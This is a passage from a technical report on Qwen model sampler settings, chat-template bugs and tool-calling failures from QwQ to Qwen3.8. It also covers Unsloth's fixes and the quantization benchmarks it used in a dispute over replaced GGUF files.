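Unsloth's guide lists several fallbacks if the model still loops, and some of them contradict its main advice. Unsloth warns about repetition penalties above 1.0, then suggests raising the penalty to 1.2 or 1.3. This would do nothing with Han's sampler list, and would bring the problem back with the default list. Unsloth also reports that a DRY multiplier of 0.8 caused syntax errors, especially in code, but then suggests 0.8 as a fallback.

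The advice on min-p changed too. Han's announcement recommended 0.1 to remove unlikely tokens. The later guide says llama.cpp's default of 0.1 may cause problems and tells users to override it with 0, though its main commands use 0.01. Further down, the guide recommends 0.1 again, this time with a temperature of 1.5 and with top-k and top-p off. That combination comes from research on more varied and creative writing, and it looks like a poor choice for code. In the earlier example, a temperature of 1.5 cuts the correct token's probability to 63%, about as much as a repetition penalty of 1.1 does.

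Users' experiences don't settle much either. In *QwQ-32B-Q5_K_M Cyclically thinking*, yorktown described running a 5-bit version of the model in Ollama. The model answered a question about El Niño, then wrote a follow-up question about La Niña as if the user had asked it and began answering that. After reading Unsloth's guide, yorktown reported that the problem stopped with a repetition penalty of 1.1 and a min-p of 0.1.

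yorktown's new settings included a penalty of 1.1, a new sampler order, a chat template and a limit on output length. The template is a more likely explanation for the improvement than the penalty or the sampler order, because a model that writes the user's next question has failed to stop at the end of its own turn. The penalty probably didn't help, since 1.1 was already Ollama's default. The new sampler order couldn't have helped, because *llm sampling parameters guide* lists custom ordering as unavailable in Ollama. yorktown later switched to a penalty of 1.0 and a min-p of 0, found that the model performed better, and apologized for the earlier advice. Another user in the thread was still getting reasoning with no final reply.

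The sensible starting point for QwQ is Alibaba's settings with the repetition penalty off. Someone who still gets loops can try a small presence penalty or a mild DRY setting, and check that the sampler they are using is in the sampler list.

### Settings for QwQ and later models

Recommendations for later Qwen models rely more on the presence penalty.

| Model | Recommended settings | Source of the advice |
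|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 to 40, min-p 0, repetition penalty 1.0; presence penalty 0 to 2 if it repeats | Alibaba |
| QwQ-32B in llama.cpp | As above, but with top-k 40, min-p 0.01, DRY multiplier 0.5 and Han's sampler order | Han and Unsloth |
| Qwen3-2507 | Presence penalty 0 to 2 to reduce endless repetition | Unsloth |
| Qwen3-Coder | Repetition penalty 1.05; min-p 0 | Alibaba for the penalty, Unsloth for min-p |
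| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p 0, both penalties off | Unsloth |
| Qwen3.8-27B, non-thinking | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.80, top-k 20, min-p 0, presence penalty 1.5, repetition penalty 1.0 | Unsloth |

A presence penalty does less damage than a repetition penalty when scores are high. If the correct token scores 20 and its rival scores 16, at a temperature of 0.7, a presence penalty of 1.5 leaves the correct token at 97%, while a repetition penalty of 1.5 leaves it at about 2%. But with scores of 5.0 and 4.2, the same presence penalty cuts the correct token's probability from 76% to 27%.

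Anyone who saved Han's sampler list for QwQ should delete it before running these later models in llama.cpp, because it would silently switch off the presence penalty that Unsloth recommends for Qwen3.8 in non-thinking mode and the repetition penalty that Alibaba recommends for Qwen3-Coder.

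## What broke in the chat templates from QwQ to Qwen3.8, and how did Alibaba respond?

Most of the template faults from QwQ to Qwen3.8 arose because Alibaba's templates used code that other programs couldn't run, or couldn't handle messages those programs send. Unsloth fixed several of these faults, but its fixes didn't always solve the problems users reported, and in one case it was also replacing faulty files of its own. Alibaba gave Unsloth early access to new models, but there is no sign that it publicly confirmed any particular template fix. Unsloth announced most of the fixes in unsigned documentation, not in posts by Daniel Han.

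### The think tag

QwQ's template ends each prompt with an opening think tag, which forces the model to reason, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains. The output therefore lacks the opening tag, which some chat programs need to recognize the reasoning. A user can delete the tag from the template, but then the model has to write it and may answer without reasoning.

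It's hard to call this a bug in Alibaba's file, since the tag does what Alibaba wanted. It would be better to fix the program that displays the answer. The first Qwen3 models avoided the problem by writing the tag themselves. Their template adds an empty pair of think tags only when the user turns thinking off.

Alibaba went back to putting the opening tag in the prompt with Qwen3-Thinking-2507, and Qwen3.8's template does the same. In *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, the independent developer nrrso tells users to turn on vLLM's reasoning parser, which can separate the reasoning from the answer without an opening tag.

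### Qwen3's first day

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025. That day, Unsloth announced in its Qwen3 guide that its GGUFs "now work on ALL inference engines", including llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio, which implies that they hadn't before. The guide doesn't give a cause.

The template plausibly caused the problem because it was much more complicated than QwQ's. It searches the conversation backwards for the user's last real question, then deletes any reasoning before that point. Python has a shorthand for reversing a list, but llama.cpp and LM Studio don't use Python's version of Jinja and may not support it. If that was the cause, Alibaba's template was valid but not portable. But the notice mentions only Unsloth's own files, so a mistake in the conversion is also possible.

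### Qwen3-Coder and the "universal" failure

A tool call is a request from the model to a program, for instance to read a file or look up the weather. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. In an example from Unsloth's *Qwen3-Coder*, a user asks for the temperature in San Francisco and the model writes:

```
<function=get_current_temperature>
<parameter=location>
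San Francisco, CA, USA
</parameter>
</function>
```

The model also puts a pair of tool_call tags around this. Qwen3's general instruct models use JSON for the same job, as bold84 pointed out to llama.cpp's developers. Their version would look like this:

```
{"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA, USA"}}
```

A reply on Qwen's page for the 30B model explains the change. To save a long program to a file using JSON, a model has to escape every quotation mark and line break in the code, and one mistake breaks the call. In the new format, it can write the code without escaping it.

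Unsloth reported that tool calling was broken in all uploads of Qwen3-Coder, not just its own. An error log that a user posted on Unsloth's page shows one way it failed. The template has to describe the available tools before the model reads anything. It has ready-made code for four standard fields in a tool's description (type, description, enum and required), and for any other field it runs extra code that replaces certain characters in the field's name. llama.cpp stopped at that replacement with the message "Value is not callable: null", probably because its version of Jinja had no replace function.

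The user had only typed "Hello" in Crush, a coding tool. Crush evidently sends its tool descriptions with every message, so even a greeting caused the error. Unsloth similarly explained that Roo Code and other coding tools use nonstandard fields, and changed the template to handle them.

Alibaba probably wrote the faulty line, but the log doesn't prove it, because the template in the log already carried Unsloth's copyright notice. Somebody proposed a change titled "Update Jinja template for Jinja version compatibility" on Qwen's own page, which suggests that the official file had the same sort of problem.

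Unsloth announced its new template on 5 August 2025, according to the notice's title on user Gian-Carlo Pascutto's Hugging Face activity page. People with the 30B model could download just the template. Unsloth told people with the 480B model to replace the first of the download's several files or load the template separately.

### Why Roo Code still failed

The repair didn't help some of the people who had complained. Unsloth's test was a question about the weather in San Francisco today and tomorrow, with two simple functions available. One user ran an early version of this test successfully, but the model failed in Roo Code straight afterwards. Another installed the updated template, but Roo Code still got stuck trying to read a file.

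Another participant explained that Roo Code didn't send its tools through the template, so no change to the template's tool section could fix the problem. Roo Code instead described the tools in the prompt, in its own XML format. Qwen3-Coder had learned a different XML format, and it sometimes produced calls that matched neither.

One user also got errors in Roo Code with Alibaba's hosted version of the model, which didn't involve Unsloth's files or llama.cpp. The hosted model worked well for the same user in Qwen Code, Alibaba's own coding tool, so the remaining trouble was probably a mismatch between the model and Roo Code.

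llama.cpp had a separate problem with reading the model's replies. In one log, the model started a call in its own format, but llama.cpp expected JSON after the function name and crashed. On 18 November 2025 llama.cpp's developers merged hksdpc255's *common* (2025), which added a general parser for XML-style calls and listed Qwen3-Coder among the supported models. That was more than three months after Unsloth had announced its fix.

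### Qwen3-Coder-Next's loops

In early 2026, looping returned for people running Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80B coding model, in llama.cpp. The cause this time was a bug in llama.cpp, not the template or samplers. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3-Coder-Next*, llama.cpp's developers fixed the looping on 4 February by correcting a calculation called key_gdiff.

Most of this model's layers don't look back at every earlier token. They keep a running memory S, a grid of numbers that llama.cpp updates after each chunk of text. In simplified form, the update is

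S_new = exp(G) S_old + Σₜ exp(G − gₜ) kₜ uₜᵀ

where uₜ is the information from token t and kₜ is a key that works like an address for storing it. The negative numbers gₜ and G measure how far the memory has faded by token t and by the end of the chunk, so older information counts for less. Judging by its name, key_gdiff is the term exp(G − gₜ) kₜ. If the program gets it wrong, it stores information at the wrong strength and carries the error into every later chunk. A model with a damaged memory of what it has written could easily repeat itself.

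Changing the repetition penalty or the template would at best have hidden this fault. Unsloth told people to update llama.cpp and also to download its files again, even though the bug wasn't in the files. The new download was probably needed because Unsloth runs a model on sample text to see which weights need the most precision, and the bug would have distorted those measurements.

### Qwen3.5's tool calls

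Unsloth fixed another tool-calling fault in Qwen3.5's template in late February 2026. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5* calls the fix "universal" and says it applies to any format and any uploader. Unsloth doesn't describe the fault, but a universal fix makes sense if the fault was in Alibaba's template, since every converter copies that template.

Other developers do describe a fault that fits. After a tool call, the program sends the whole conversation back to the model, including the call and its arguments. Many programs send those arguments as a single string of JSON. In *Qwen 3.5 tool calling*, fcorneli reports that Qwen3.5's template needs separate names and values, and describes having to patch the LangChain library to supply them. nrrso reports the same fault in the official Qwen3.8 template, where it causes the error "Can only get item pairs from a mapping". The first tool call can therefore succeed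 and the next request fail, because the template can't format the first call's arguments.

The original Qwen3 template didn't have this problem because it checked whether the arguments were already a string and, if so, printed them unchanged. That works for JSON, but the newer format needs a separate block for each argument, so the template has to parse the string first.

Unsloth's version of the Qwen3.5 template helped some users without solving the problem. In *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user reported these results for the 35B model in vLLM:

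| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| No fixes | Every run failed |
| Unsloth's template and vLLM's XML parser | About half the runs failed |
| A template by allanchan339 and the same parser | About 10% of runs failed |

The user doesn't say how many runs there were. If the last figure means one failure in ten, a setup that failed half the time would do that well in only about 1% of ten-run tests, so allanchan339's template probably was better for this user. Others disagreed about the XML parser. One person's agent worked for six hours with it, while another person got errors from it in OpenCode and did better with the older parser.

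### Was Unsloth repairing its own files?

Unsloth uploaded GGUFs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 24 February 2026 and replaced them three days later, advertising the new ones as state of the art. Critics in an online discussion said the replacement was really a bug fix. They thought Unsloth had stored some sensitive layers in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, and had damaged its popular Q4_K_XL file. Han called this false. He said only the old Q4_K_XL had slightly worse perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample text, and the other files were fine.

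Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) largely supports the critics' view of the cause. It finds that MXFP4 "is much worse on many tensors" (blocks of weights) and recommends another 4-bit format. Unsloth also stopped using MXFP4 in its Q2_K_XL and Q3_K_XL files, so the format had been used in more files than the one Han singled out.

The benchmarks rely mainly on KL divergence (KLD), which compares the compressed model's predictions with the original's:

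D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the original model gives token i, and qᵢ is the probability that the compressed model gives it. A score of zero means the predictions are identical. The "99.9% KLD" column below gives the value that only one prediction in a thousand exceeds. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| 4-bit file of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Size (GB) | Perplexity | Mean KLD | 99.9% KLD |
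|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth Q4_K_XL | 19.17 | 6.592 | 0.0137 | 0.410 |
| Unsloth Q4_K_M | 18.49 | 6.605 | 0.0192 | 0.548 |
| Unsloth MXFP4_MOE | 18.17 | 6.600 | 0.0272 | 0.779 |
| bartowski Q4_K_M | 19.77 | 6.610 | 0.0182 | 0.577 |
| AesSedai Q4_K_M | 20.62 | 6.567 | 0.0096 | 0.317 |

Unsloth's Q4_K_XL does well for its size. It beats bartowski's larger file on all three measures, while AesSedai's file is more accurate but 1.45 GB larger. Unsloth's MXFP4 file has almost twice the 99.9% KLD of its Q4_K_XL. The table has only one row for Unsloth's Q4_K_XL, apparently the replacement, so it doesn't show whether the withdrawn file was only "slightly" worse.

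Han also argued that perplexity and KLD can mislead. Unsloth's example compares two conversions of another model, MiniMax-M2.5. Unsloth's file was the smaller of the two and scored worse on both measures, but it did better on tests of coding and knowledge. This is a fair warning about small differences in scores, but a weak defence of the old Qwen3.5 file, because Unsloth used the same measures to reject MXFP4 and advertise the replacement.

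Unsloth replaced the files again on 5 March, mainly to reduce the largest errors. The maximum KLD for Q4_K_XL fell from 5.894 to 2.877, and the file grew by about 8%. If the original model was certain of the next token, the old maximum would mean the compressed model gave that token a probability of about 0.3%, and the new maximum would mean about 6%.

The critics were right that Unsloth had its own fault to fix. But the tool-calling bug was separate, and nothing in the dispute suggests that Unsloth caused it.

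### What Unsloth changed for Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8

Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* lists support for the "developer" role and better handling of nested objects in tool calls. Tools such as OpenAI's Codex put their standing instructions in a developer message, which Alibaba's template rejects. froggeric's independent *Fixed Chat Templates for Qwen 3.5 & 3.6* (2026) lists this rejection among the official templates' faults, along with tool calls that fail in C++ programs and empty reasoning blocks that waste space.

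Unsloth made similar changes for Qwen3.8. nrrso, who merged them into another template, credits Unsloth with four repairs:

- The template accepts developer messages and combines them with the system message.
- It treats a reasoning effort of "high" as Qwen's "xhigh" instead of stopping with an error.
- It no longer insists on a question from the user. Long agent sessions can end up with nothing but tool results in the user's messages, and *buun Qwen3.6 chat template* reports that the official Qwen3.6 template then crashes with "No user query found."
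- It gives a clear error when a tool call has no function name.

nrrso took the repair for JSON arguments from allanchan339 instead, together with one for unfinished reasoning, which can trap a tool call inside the think tags. froggeric's *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* also reports a crash in the official Qwen3.8 template connected with the setting that turns thinking on or off.

Users disagree about whether the models themselves improved. On the NVIDIA forum, the user who had tested Qwen3.5 saw one failure in eight runs of Qwen3.6 without repairing the template, and another user advised leaving the official template alone. But in a discussion on Alibaba's page for Qwen3.8-27B, people complained that the model still had Qwen3.6's tool-call problem. They posted no error messages, so it's hard to tell which problem they meant.

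Replacing a template has risks too. nrrso argues that many people who fix a bug in a template cause another by rewording instructions the model saw in training. For example, some templates forbid the model from writing anything before a tool call, although Alibaba's own instructions allow it. Accepting a developer message is fairly safe by this standard, because the model still receives it as an ordinary system message.

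### Alibaba's response

Alibaba has been friendly to Unsloth in public. Qwen's official documentation includes *Unsloth*, a page on training Qwen3 models with Unsloth's software. The page reads much like Unsloth's advertising, with promises of double the speed and 70% less memory, and it doesn't mention template repairs. Unsloth thanked the Qwen team for its collaboration on Qwen3 and later for "day zero access" to Qwen3.5. The tool-calling fault in Qwen3.5 evidently wasn't caught during early access, since Unsloth fixed it after the release.

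Unsloth says it told the Qwen team about its Qwen3-Coder repairs, but Alibaba has not publicly confirmed this. The closest thing to a staff response is the reply about the XML format on Qwen's page. Its wording, "We constrain XML tags", suggests that the writer worked on the model, but it explains what correct output looks like and doesn't discuss Unsloth's fix. The proposed compatibility change on the same page may be related to Unsloth's work. One user there wondered whether it was the same template, and nobody answered.

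Alibaba doesn't seem to have adopted all of Unsloth's repairs in its official templates. froggeric had listed the missing developer role as a fault by May 2026, and Unsloth had added the role to its Qwen3.6 files. When Alibaba released Qwen3.8 in August, the official template still lacked the role, so nrrso had to take it from Unsloth's template. Alibaba may have left it out on purpose, since the role comes from OpenAI's tools, but it hasn't publicly explained why.
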